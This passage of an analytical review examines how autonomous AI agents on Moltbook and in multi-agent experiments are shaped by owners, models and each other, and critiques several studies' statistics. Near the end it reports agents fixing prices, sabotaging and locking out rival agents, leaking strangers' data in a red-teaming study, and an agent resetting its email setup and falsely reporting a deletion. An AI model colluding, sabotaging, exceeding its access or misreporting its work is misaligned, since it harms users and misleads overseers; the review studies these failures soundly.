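The evidence is weaker for the behaviours classified as model-driven. None of the six edits concerned self-descriptions, vocabulary or tone, so there was little reason to expect those to change. Zerhoudi and colleagues give no before-and-after figures for them and describe their observations about vocabulary as qualitative. They also classify agents' absence from the threads they started as model-driven in one section and instruction-driven in another.

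Moltbook's edits left the model unchanged, and also OpenClaw's default personality file, which begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Many agents wrote about AI identity in similar terms, possibly because their owners left that file alone. The thirteen-agent experiment is more informative because it changed the personality file while keeping the model fixed. Contrarian used disagreement phrases three times as often as the control, so an agreeable tone is at most a default that an owner can override.

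Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, examined how OpenClaw assembles the text that a model receives. For one representative agent, this included about 25,300 tokens (word fragments) before any post from the feed:

- about 9,600 for the system prompt;
- 8,000 for descriptions of tools;
- 3,430 for configuration files;
- 3,750 for the state of its Moltbook activity;
- 500 for the platform's current instructions.

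A typical 200-token post added less than 0.8%. The researchers argue that this structure explains much of what agents write. Personality and work files lead agents to write about themselves and their tasks. OpenClaw doesn't automatically save what agents read in the feed, so they tend to give generic replies and rarely continue a conversation. The default personality file also describes waking up "fresh" each session, with files for memory, which encourages posts about impermanence. Li attributed the consciousness theme to human seeding, but this text is in the default file even if the owner never sends a prompt.

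Instructions that make up a small share of the text may still have a large influence. Tool descriptions take up 16 times as much space as Moltbook's instructions but probably have much less effect on what an agent posts about. Dube and colleagues inspected only one agent's set-up and haven't tested their prediction that a shorter personality file would reduce posts about the self. They accept that some output comes from patterns learned in training. For example, one agent compared checking a skill's source to authenticating hadith, the reported sayings of Muhammad. No identity file contains that analogy, but the researchers think it fits the files' cues about vulnerability and provenance, which may have helped prompt it.

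Owners may also influence their agents without writing any instructions. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared posts by 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X. Of 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style, 37 were correlated between owner and agent. The correlations were weak, with a median of 0.067, so owners' ranks on a typical feature accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in agents' ranks. The correlations were about as strong among agents with no public biography, and the researchers infer that agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use.

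That inference is uncertain because an agent without a public biography can still have a detailed personality file. Some owners may also have dictated posts, and the researchers' main checks for this rely on posting times. But if the inference is right, dividing the influences on an agent's behaviour into instructions and model is too simple, because the agent's notes and its owner's documents are neither.

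### Following instructions and being autonomous

*When Agents Talk* argues that Moltbook's agents aren't fully autonomous because people's configuration files determine what they believe and which topics they take up. There is a good case for this. An owner can reverse an agent's values by editing a paragraph, and the agent may argue for the new values at its next heartbeat. A person given such an order could refuse because of their other commitments. If an agent's only commitments are in the text it receives, it has nothing to weigh an instruction against, so it can hardly be said to decide to follow it.

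People also change their behaviour overnight when they get new instructions. An employee who starts filing weekly reports because of a new policy hasn't lost her autonomy, because she may see the point of the policy and could object or resign if she didn't. A competent worker's behaviour should change when the job does, so sensitivity to instructions doesn't by itself show a lack of autonomy. Instructions also leave a lot open. The shared checklist in the thirteen-agent experiment required comments on interesting posts, but the agent had to decide which posts were interesting and what to say about them.

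The second argument seems right about sensitivity, but it depends on the employee being able to refuse for a reason, and none of these experiments tested whether agents can do that. Ignoring Moltbook's advice to upvote doesn't count as refusal if the advice wasn't in the model's context at the time. A direct test would keep an instruction's wording and position the same while varying the reason given for it, or whether it came from the owner or a stranger. Agents that complied only when the reason was good or the source had authority would be showing evidence of discretion. That evidence would have little bearing on definitions of autonomy based on the absence of a human, and it wouldn't show that the agents had chosen their own goals.

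### Dispositions and training

There is a similar disagreement about whether behaviour that persists when the instructions change or almost disappear is the agent's own. One view is that a trait belongs to an agent if it is stable, affects behaviour in many situations and doesn't depend on who is giving the orders, even if it came from training. Nobody chooses their genes or upbringing either, but a patient person's patience is still their own. Opus 4.1's turn to philosophy may be such a trait, though three short runs are not much evidence that it is stable.

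The opposing view is that training is closer to instruction than to upbringing. A developer rewards the responses it wants, and the model then produces them without being told to in a prompt. Zerhoudi and colleagues themselves attribute the agreeable tone to developers training models to be agreeable. On this view, "model-driven" behaviour follows the developer's instructions instead of the owner's. The persistence of a behaviour also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent endorses it, since people keep habits they would rather lose. Szeider attributes the patterns in his experiment to training data and model design, not to genuine self-awareness.

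Persistent behaviour can reasonably be called a disposition, as brittleness is a disposition of glass. It mostly belongs to the model, however, because thousands of agents with different owners may share it. Whether it is also an agent's own in the procedural sense depends on what the agent would do if it could change the disposition. The researchers in the thirteen-agent experiment did not let agents edit their personality files, to prevent their personalities from drifting. A follow-up could reverse a trait in the file, let some agents edit the file, and test whether they restore the original trait. A sceptic could still attribute the restoration to training, but would need to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to people and their upbringing.

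## Measuring whether agents influence one another

Researchers can test how much an agent's owner and platform affect its behaviour by changing the agent's files. The posts an agent reads may also affect it, and on Moltbook most of these come from other agents. Formulas exist for measuring how much of a system's future depends on the system itself and how much on its surroundings, but researchers studying Moltbook have mostly used simpler measures, such as how often agents reply to each other and whether their writing changes afterwards.

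### Dividing up an agent's next state

Let S be an agent's current state, E the state of its surroundings, and S′ the agent's next state. On Moltbook, S might be the topic of the agent's last post, E the topic at the top of its feed, and S′ the topic of its next post.

The formulas use mutual information, written I(X;Y), which is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. The usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one fair coin flip. Mutual information is zero if X and Y are unrelated, and 1 bit if Y is a fair coin flip and X reveals the result. I(X;Y|Z) is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z.

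Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, use three such quantities to distinguish biological individuals from their environments:

- A* = I(S′;S) is how well the system's present state predicts its next one.
- A = I(S′;S|E) is how much the system's present state adds to the prediction once the environment is known.
- nC = I(S′;E|S), or non-closure, is how much the environment adds once the system's present state is known.

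A* and A are both measures of autonomy, related by the identity A* + nC = A + I(S′;E), because each side equals the total information that S and E together give about S′. A* counts everything about S′ that the system's own state S could have predicted, while A counts only what S adds to what the environment E already predicts.

Suppose that S and E are each set to one of two topics, memory or cryptocurrency, by independent fair coin flips. The table gives the results in bits for three rules that an agent might follow.

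| Rule for the next post | A* | A | nC | I(S′;E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the feed (S′ = E) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat the last post's topic (S′ = S) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or: memory if S and E differ, cryptocurrency if they match | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are as expected. Under the exclusive-or rule, neither the agent's last topic nor the feed alone helps predict the next topic, but together they determine it completely. A* therefore assigns this agent no autonomy, while A assigns it as much as it assigns the agent that ignores its feed.

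The measures also disagree when the feed duplicates the agent's own state, for example by mostly showing the agent's earlier posts. If the agent keeps repeating its topic, A* is 1 and A is 0. Non-closure is also 0, but Krakauer and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the system causally independent of its environment. The environment may still be affecting the system in ways that the system's present state already predicts.

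In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) recommend a finer division called partial information decomposition. It splits the total into unique information, which only S or only E provides; redundant information, which either provides by itself; and synergistic information, which is available only from both together. A* is the agent's unique information plus the redundant part, and A is the agent's unique information plus the synergistic part. The two measures therefore differ only over information that can't be credited to the agent alone.

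The decomposition has four unknowns and only three equations, so a researcher has to choose a definition of redundancy. Some proposed definitions rest on incompatible requirements. The full calculation is also impractical with six or more sources.

Before calculating anything, a researcher has to decide what belongs to S. Krakauer and colleagues suggest widening the boundary until adding more no longer improves the prediction. Neither autonomy measure can fall as the system grows, so counting an OpenClaw agent's memory file as part of the agent could raise its score, and counting its owner could raise it again. With the owner included, the score would describe the agent and owner as a pair, which isn't what most people want to know.

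The scores also depend on the time scale. If a researcher checks every minute on an agent that wakes every four hours, the agent will almost always be idle. This leaves very little uncertainty to explain, so every score is close to zero.

### Granger autonomy

A related measure, Granger causality, uses ordinary regression. One series of measurements "Granger-causes" a second if the past of both series predicts the second's future better than the second's past alone. Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, adapted this idea to measure self-determination. A variable is "G-autonomous" if adding its own past to the past of its surroundings improves predictions of its future.

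Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, extended the measure to groups of variables. For a single variable, it compares the errors of two regressions:

G-autonomy = ln(error variance using the surroundings' past ÷ error variance after adding the variable's own past)

Suppose a researcher predicts how many posts an agent will make each day. When the predictions use only the feed's past activity, their errors have a variance of 4. Adding the agent's own earlier counts reduces the variance to 1, so the agent's G-autonomy is ln(4/1), or about 1.39. If the agent's earlier counts didn't improve the predictions, its G-autonomy would be 0.

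G-autonomy is the regression version of A, because it attributes to the agent only what its surroundings leave unexplained. Barrett and colleagues prove that Granger causality is twice the corresponding information measure when the variables are normally distributed. By the same reasoning, G-autonomy is then twice A, if both are calculated over the same histories with natural logarithms.

Barrett and colleagues also show that the measure can fail for single variables. If an autonomous variable is duplicated exactly, neither copy appears autonomous, because each one's future can already be predicted from the other's past. The pair is still autonomous when measured jointly. This could be a problem on Moltbook, where many agents share default files. Ning Li found one batch of 167 accounts with names based on "coalition_node". If these accounts behave alike, each could appear to be controlled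 by the others.

### Clocks and unseen owners

Very simple machines can score high on these measures because they are predictable. If someone reads a twelve-hour clock once an hour, each reading determines the next, so A* is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. That is more than any agent in the table could score, since those agents had only two topics. A has the same value if the recorded surroundings are unrelated to the time. With enough past readings, the regression would have no error, and the clock's G-autonomy would be infinite.

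Adding a second clock to the surroundings reduces the first clock's A to zero, even though the first clock has not changed. Similarly, including the time of day in E could remove most of the measured autonomy of an agent that posts on a heartbeat. An agent whose reasoning produces something new in every post would score low either way, because its past would predict its future poorly.

An unseen owner causes a different error. Suppose an owner flips a coin once to choose between the two topics, then tells the agent every day to write about the chosen one. A researcher who sees only the posts and an unrelated feed will find that each post's topic perfectly predicts the next, so A is 1 bit. If E included the owner's messages, they would already predict every topic, and A would be 0 for the same posts. Outsiders can't see owners' messages on Moltbook, so a high score there could mean either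 that the agent determines its own behaviour or that its owner is consistent.

Barrett and colleagues discuss partial Granger causality, a correction for influences that nobody measured. It works only if the hidden influence affects all the measured variables about equally. It might therefore correct for a news story that every agent reads, but not for messages an owner sends to only one agent.

An intervention would be more reliable. *Hybrid Life* (Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues, 2022) describes a method by Kolchinsky and Wolpert that scrambles the information between a system and its environment to separate causal influence from correlation. For an agent, this could mean replacing its feed with randomly chosen posts and seeing what changes. Owners could do this with their own agents, but researchers who only read Moltbook can't.

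### Ten agents and a hidden number

No published study appears to have calculated A, A* or G-autonomy for Moltbook's agents. The nearest application to language models is *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), which used information decomposition to study groups playing a guessing game. Ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know how many others there were or what they had guessed. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too high" in the same way, the total tends to swing back and forth, so they do better if they respond differently from one another.

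Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

One of Riedl's tests asks whether the group's present error V predicts its next error V′ better than the separate guesses X₁ to X₁₀ do:

score = I(V;V′) − [I(X₁;V′) + … + I(X₁₀;V′)]

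A positive score suggests that the group contains predictive information that the agents don't have separately. The score can miss synergy because it subtracts shared information once for each agent that has it.

About 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05 on this test, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. But combining the p-values of all the groups gave a highly significant result, and the typical score was above zero in every condition after a correction for bias. This is evidence of a weak tendency toward synergy across hundreds of groups, but it doesn't identify particular groups that clearly had synergy. It also depends heavily on the p-values being well calibrated.

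Another test measures synergy between pairs of agents by using their present guesses to predict their next ones. The raw score can be positive even when the agents don't interact. Suppose two agents ignore each other and each keeps repeating its own coin flip. Their joint next state contains 2 bits, and each agent's present state reveals 1 of them. Under either definition of redundancy that Riedl uses, the calculation gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

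Riedl guards against such errors by comparing the scores with those from shuffled data. One shuffle shifts each agent's guesses in time, which preserves the agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others. Two independent repeaters would score about the same before and after this shuffle, so the comparison should stop them from counting as coordinated. Short games also bias the estimates upward. To limit this bias, Riedl reduces each guess to one of two values and checks the results with several other corrections.

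The instruction to think about others had its clearest effect on a third measure, how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error. This measure was near zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive in the last. But three agents' guesses predicted the error hardly any better than the guesses of the best two, so Riedl attributes the effect to alignment between pairs of agents.

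The conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the number. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, though groups with both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need to share a goal and contribute different things.

The study measures coordination in a group, not the autonomy of its members. An instruction from the researcher changed how the agents coordinated. Riedl also notes that this kind of synergy occurs in simple systems without sophisticated cognition. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. Moltbook has no common task, so anyone applying this criterion there would first have to choose an outcome.

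### Who answers whom

Reciprocity is the share of links in a network that go both ways. Li drew a link from one agent to another if the first commented on a post by the second. Of the 68,207 links, 1.09% were reciprocated (371 pairs). Li gives a range of 20–30% for human social networks.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* reports 19.7% reciprocity for the site's first three and a half days, and cites 30–70% for some human networks. Much of the gap between the two Moltbook figures may come from how the studies define a link. If one agent comments on another's post and the second agent replies underneath, *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* counts the reply as a link back. Li counts only comments on posts, so two agents could have a long exchange under one post without any reciprocity in Li's network.

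Li also had only 11.6% of the comments made during the fourteen days. A reciprocated link is visible only if the sample includes both directions. If each link had an independent 11.6% chance of inclusion, a measured reciprocity of 1.09% would imply a true reciprocity of about 9.4%. This is only a rough illustration, because Li collected nearly everything at first and later favoured busy discussions. Still, Li's figure isn't directly comparable with those from complete human networks.

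Both figures are far higher than chance. If the links in Li's network of 22,620 agents were placed at random, about 0.013% would be reciprocated, so the observed share is roughly 80 times as high. The 19.7% figure is about 100 times the chance rate in its smaller network. Very active accounts would often comment on each other anyway, which probably explains some of the excess, but the figures don't show that agents choose whom to answer at random.

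Li also examined how pairs of agents first made contact. In 85.9% of cases, one agent commented on a post by the other that had fewer than ten upvotes, and in only 0.8% did contact come through a mention. Li concludes that agents meet passively through the feed, whereas people seek each other out. But the number of upvotes doesn't show how an agent found a post. An agent that looked up a particular author and commented on their newest post would fall into the same category. People on Reddit also often meet by answering a stranger's post, so Reddit would be a fairer comparison than a network of friends.

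The evidence that conversations are short is stronger, because it appears in several datasets. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments responded directly to a post rather than to another comment. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* found that 93.5% of comments got no reply and that no thread went deeper than five levels. Human threads on Reddit commonly reach ten or more levels when a conversation develops. Posts that received any comments typically got the first within 24 seconds, so slow responses don't explain the lack of conversation.

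Shared wording would be a poor measure of influence on Moltbook. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates accounted for 16.1% of all messages. Several of these templates advertised cryptocurrency or asked for money. Accounts that posted the same template would appear to influence one another strongly, even though a script could have produced every copy.

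### Whether comments respond to the post

In *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) tested whether comments on Moltbook were related to the posts they appeared under. Their data covered about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from the platform's first three weeks. For about 50,000 of the comments, they counted the words each shared with its own post, ignoring common words such as "the", and subtracted its average overlap with ten random posts. By this measure, 65% of the comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their posts.

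The median comment had 22 tokens, and a short comment can respond to a post without repeating its words. For example, "I doubt that would scale" might be a fair criticism of a technical proposal that contains none of those words. Shekkizhar and Earle therefore repeated the test with text embeddings, which represent passages as lists of numbers so that those with similar meanings have similar lists. Of the comments that had no words in common with their post, 29% were meaningfully closer to it than to random posts. The word-overlap test had missed some responses, but most of these comments still looked generic.

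Shekkizhar and Earle also had a language model judge 2,000 pairs of posts and comments. It classified 28% of the comments as spam, 22% as off topic and 13% as substantive. They chose fixed numbers of comments with high, zero and negative overlap and didn't weight each group by how common it is on Moltbook, so these percentages aren't estimates for the whole site. A second model chose the same category for about two-thirds of the comments it checked.

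The share of words that were new to the discussion also fell as comments accumulated, to 32% by the fifteenth comment on a post and 10% by the thirtieth. Shekkizhar and Earle interpret this as agents repeating what others have said. However, new words become rarer in any discussion as it gets longer, and without a human comparison we can't tell whether this happens unusually fast on Moltbook. A comment can also make a new argument using words already used in the discussion.

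The low word overlap between comments and posts is better evidence for what Shekkizhar and Earle call "interaction theater", activity that looks like discussion but contains little exchange. That description fits less well for the 5% of comments that replied to other comments. On a scale from 0 to 1, these replies had an average word overlap of 0.095 with the comments they answered, compared with 0.024 between top-level comments and their posts. Agents may respond better when they have a specific message to answer, or, as Shekkizhar and Earle acknowledge, the agents that use the reply function may be more sophisticated.

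### Whether contact changes an agent

An agent could write a relevant comment and be unaffected by the exchange afterwards. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for lasting changes, which they call socialization and define as adaptation caused by sustained interaction, beyond any drift that would have happened anyway. They measured it by comparing embeddings of agents' posts.

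In their first test, Li and colleagues split each agent's posts into an earlier and a later half and compared the average embedding of each. Most agents' posts changed only modestly and in no common direction, and they were as likely to move away from the site's average content as towards it. Agents with more posts changed less. The researchers interpret this as greater inertia, but averages over more posts also vary less by chance, so these agents would look more stable even if they were no more consistent.

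The researchers also tested whether agents learn from votes. For each group of ten consecutive posts by an agent, they identified the top and bottom 30% by score, then checked whether the agent's next ten posts became more like the popular ones and less like the unpopular ones. The shifts were centred on zero and looked almost the same after the researchers shuffled the scores. Agents therefore didn't seem to adjust their content in response to votes, though the test can't show whether they had seen them.

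In the most direct test of influence between agents, Li and colleagues took a post that another agent had commented on and compared it with the 20 posts the commenter wrote before commenting and the 20 it wrote afterwards. If the post had influenced the commenter, the later posts should have been more similar to it than the earlier ones were. They generally weren't, and the results were much the same when the researchers replaced the post with a random one from the same day.

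Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence". The test is sensible, but it could miss influence in several ways. If an agent writes one post in response to what it read and 19 about other things, the average will barely move. Embeddings mostly reflect a passage's subject, so an agent that changes its opinion without changing the subject may appear unaffected. Agents may also comment on posts that resemble what they are already writing about. Their similarity to those posts would then tend to fall over time, which could hide a real effect. The random posts don't control for this, because the agents didn't choose them.

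The test also needs accounts with many posts before and after a comment, and these accounts may be more likely than others to be scripts. It also has no human comparison. A person who comments on a stranger's post probably doesn't write noticeably differently over their next 20 posts.

Li and colleagues also looked for lasting leaders. They ranked agents each day by PageRank, which gives higher scores to accounts that get attention from other high-scoring accounts. Only a few agents stood out on any day, and they weren't the same ones from day to day. When they posted questions asking agents to name influential users, the answers didn't converge and often referred to things that didn't exist.

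High turnover could explain some of this even if agents do influence one another, because an account can't remain influential for long after it stops posting. Of the 629 accounts that Ning Li classified as autonomous in the first ten days, 474 posted nothing in the next four days.

### The half-life of human influence

Ning Li claims that human influence fades as agents reply to one another. Li reports a half-life of 0.58 reply levels for threads started by human-influenced accounts and 0.72 for threads started by autonomous ones, and calls this "an intrinsic AI dialogue forgetting mechanism".

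The half-lives come from a curve fitted to 267 threads with at least two levels of reply. The curve has the form y = a·e^(−λd) + c, where d is the depth of a reply, c is a floor that the curve approaches, and the half-life is ln 2 ÷ λ. The reported values of y are average word counts:

| Thread started by | Original post | First level of reply | Second level of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human-influenced" account | 119 words | 65 | 16 |
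| "Autonomous" account | 67 words | 68 | 38 |

Three averages are too few to test a curve with three adjustable parameters, and these averages don't have the right shape anyway. With a half-life of 0.72 levels, the autonomous threads should lose 62% of their length above the floor by the first reply, but their average length rises by one word. In the human-influenced threads, the second drop should be about 30% as large as the first, but the drops are 54 and 49 words, which is close to a straight line. An exponential curve through all three human-influenced averages would have a half-life of about seven levels and a floor of minus 464 words.

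Word count is also a poor measure of human influence. Comments are usually shorter than posts, whoever wrote the post, and a reply's length doesn't show whether it keeps a human's idea. Promotional content, which Li uses elsewhere as a sign of human involvement, was more common in first-level comments (27.8%) than in posts (21.8%), but fell to 7.2% in second-level comments.

Li argues that "human-influenced" and "autonomous" threads converge in length after two replies, but the data support a much simpler conclusion, that replies deep in a thread tend to be short. The gap shrinks from 52 words to 22, but by then the threads that began longer are less than half as long as the others. The two labels also come from the timing of posts, so errors in the timing method carry over into this comparison.

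### What low influence could mean

Leaving aside the half-life, the studies suggest that most agents on Moltbook had little lasting effect on one another in the platform's first weeks. One explanation is that the agents were independent, meaning they considered what others wrote but kept to their own views or interests. If so, other agents' posts would add little information about an agent's next state, so nC would be low for that part of its environment.

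Low nC doesn't imply high autonomy. If an agent chooses each topic with a new coin flip, neither its past nor its surroundings predict the next topic, and A*, A and nC are all zero. Li and colleagues did find that agents' content was fairly stable, which suggests that an agent's past helps predict its later content. But they also suggest that an agent's content depends on its model or initial prompt, so what they call inertia may be the owner's continuing influence through a personality file.

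Agents that are indifferent to what others write would produce many of the same results. A script that posts advertisements doesn't consider other agents' arguments, and an agent told to promote a token may read a post only to find somewhere to comment. Because spam makes up a large share of Shekkizhar and Earle's sample, indifference is a likely explanation for many comments. It probably isn't the whole explanation for low reciprocity, since Ning Li got almost the same figure after excluding the four largest comment-farm accounts.

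The agents may also have no record of what they read, since OpenClaw doesn't automatically save posts from the feed. A post could therefore affect an agent's comment in that session but not what it writes a week later. This would fit both the higher relevance of direct replies and the lack of change in later posts. Owners could test this by having some agents save a summary of every discussion while otherwise identical agents save nothing.

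Shekkizhar and Earle put more emphasis on the platform and training. Moltbook gives agents no shared task, no order for taking turns and little feedback beyond votes, while developers train language models mainly for conversations with one partner. On this view, the same agents might influence each other much more in a different setting, which designed experiments can test. Telling agents to converse may not be enough, since post authors did not join more of their own threads in the four days after Moltbook's March checklist put answering replies first.

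Even a reliable measure of influence wouldn't settle how autonomous the agents are. If autonomy is defined as self-determination, an agent that other agents rarely affect could be autonomous. But on a relational account, an agent that nothing in a discussion could change may be less autonomous.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need a log of each agent's context when it wrote, and copies of its memory files from before and after. They could then check whether the agent had seen the other post, whether its reply used anything from that post, and whether any of that material was still available the next time the agent ran. Varying the strength of the other agent's argument, like varying the reason for an instruction, could help show whether the agent had considered the argument.

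## Experiments with groups of agents

Researchers who run every agent in a group have the complete logs and instructions, which Moltbook's public record lacks. They can also repeat a situation with one thing changed, such as whether the agents can talk to one another.

A drawback of these experiments is that the researchers largely decide the agents' purpose. Autonomy can involve taking the initiative, choosing how to reach a goal, deferring to the right people and recognising when a task is beyond one's competence. Researchers usually leave agents free in one or two of these areas and settle the others in advance.

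### Choosing the method

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The researchers gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, the researchers had other agents work alone, each on an assigned part of the code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the agents working alone found 21.

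The group found more than twelve times as many flaws as the separate agents, but it also used 27 million tokens, compared with their 6.5 million. Per token, it found about three times as many. The researchers had told the separate agents to look in the core directories, while roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside them. The group found flaws at a fairly constant rate, so after 6.5 million tokens it would have found around 32 in the core directories, compared with the separate agents' 21. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable there.

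Even that comparison can't show whether communication helped, because the agents in the group could also choose where to search. A third condition, in which separate agents chose their own search areas, would distinguish the two effects. The group found 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, so the separate agents added only nine to the group's total. Anthropic still calls the methods largely complementary because they had only 12 flaws in common.

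The agents in the group chose their method. They decided where to look, built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The researchers had already chosen the goal, the projects and the review process.

When Anthropic let agents decide more for themselves, they made very similar choices. Anthropic asked each agent in one group to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which renders realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. In an early version of an experiment on building a fantasy game, 18 of 30 agents created a code branch with the same name. Anthropic expects agents with different histories to vary more, but choices this similar probably reflect the model more than any particular agent.

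In the main version of the game experiment, groups of up to 80 agents worked for 12 hours. Some formed their own teams, some had assigned roles and some took orders from an agent acting as chief executive. These arrangements made little difference, and all the games were bad. Which model the agents ran made more difference. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but few of their changes made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly by working on separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their work.

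In the pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit. In this market, known as Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers should undercut one another until prices are close to cost. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used the public listings to match prices to the penny.

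Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion, because identical sellers can also arrive at the same price by undercutting each other. The private agreements are much stronger evidence. Anthropic had supplied the profit goal and the channel, but the agents chose to fix prices.

### Deferring to other agents

Anthropic also tested how well agents pool scattered information. Groups of four discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had information the others lacked, which helped show that the other option was better. In 400 trials per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running other models.

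With most models, the groups did worse than a coin flip, which would be right half the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups evidently had enough information, but agents either didn't mention what only they knew or didn't argue for it when the group seemed to agree on something else. Anthropic notes that human groups make the same mistake.

Agents can also trust others too much. In another experiment, an agent chose between options such as travel routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The researchers didn't warn the agent, but the reports overlapped enough to expose the liar eventually. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. Making agents more sceptical in general would help with this task but hurt in the group discussions. In both experiments,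 the researchers controlled what each agent could know and observed whom it believed.

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave agents a choice that involved no facts. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's current choice and asked it to choose again. They stopped after about ten turns per agent. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree, according to *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), a report on the version of the paper published in *Science Advances* in August 2026.

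For nearly every model, the probability of choosing the first option approximately followed one formula:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the first option's lead divided by the size of the group, and β, the "majority force", is the strength of an agent's tendency to follow the majority. If 30 agents in a group of 50 hold the first option and 20 the second, m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 1 then chooses the first option about 60% of the time, and one with a β of 3.5 does so about 80% of the time. An agent with a β of 0 chooses at random.

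The same formula describes how atomic spins line up in a simple model of a magnet, so the researchers could use known results about magnets to predict when a group would agree. A majority can last only if β is above 1, and everyone agrees quickly only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size. This second threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β falls as the group grows, so agreement becomes very unlikely beyond a certain size. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. These are old models, and the measured time for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents to agree comes from a single run.

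It is unclear why β falls. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), which re-tested the result, attributes the fall to perception. Agents recognised a strong majority in a list of any length but became worse at detecting a slight one as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues found that list length made no major difference in simple counting tasks, and they connect the decline to the social framing of the prompt. Both findings could be right, since counting when asked is different from noticing a small lead without being asked. If the limit is perceptual, larger groups fail to agree because their members can't tell which side is ahead, rather than because they are more independent.

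The experiment measures only whether agents defer to a majority. The researchers supplied the options and the starting positions, and an agent couldn't abstain, argue or propose a third choice. Neither option was better, so following the majority couldn't lead an agent to a worse choice. The experiment therefore can't test De Marzo's claim, made to Öz, that conformity could lead well-behaved agents into harmful collective states.

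### Agents with incompatible tasks

In Anthropic's conflict experiment, three copies of the same model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging the others' work while protecting their own. Anthropic classified an episode as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining episodes reached none of these outcomes.

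Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes, though in some of these one agent first won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic doesn't state the truce rates for the other models. Most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 episodes ended by force or never settled, so fewer than half of each model's episodes ended in a truce. Most Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview episodes settled within two hours, but settling includes victory by force.

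This experiment is more informative about deference than the pricing game, because its agents could stop and involve a person. In many of the successful episodes, they apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to intervene. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a performance contest between the languages, and the losing agents gave up their users' tasks. Nothing in their instructions called for a contest, so this is some evidence of self-direction, and of an agent dropping an instruction for a reason. It's also a failure of deference, since no user had agreed to settle the matter that way. The agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but favoured Rust, which makes the losing agents' judgement look less impressive.

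Anthropic created the conflict and gave the agents enough access to the shared machine to fight over it. Each agent also faced copies of itself, and Mythos 5 might reach fewer truces with a model less willing to negotiate.

### Knowing when to ask

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents that had owners to consult. Four ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a Discord chat server, and could edit its own instruction files. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

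The study has no comparison condition. Its purpose was to find vulnerabilities, and one example is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another refused to reveal a social security number but then forwarded the whole email containing it.

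In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret from its owner and delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its own email setup, a drastic alternative that the researcher had approved. Ash reported success, but the message was still on the email provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the software.

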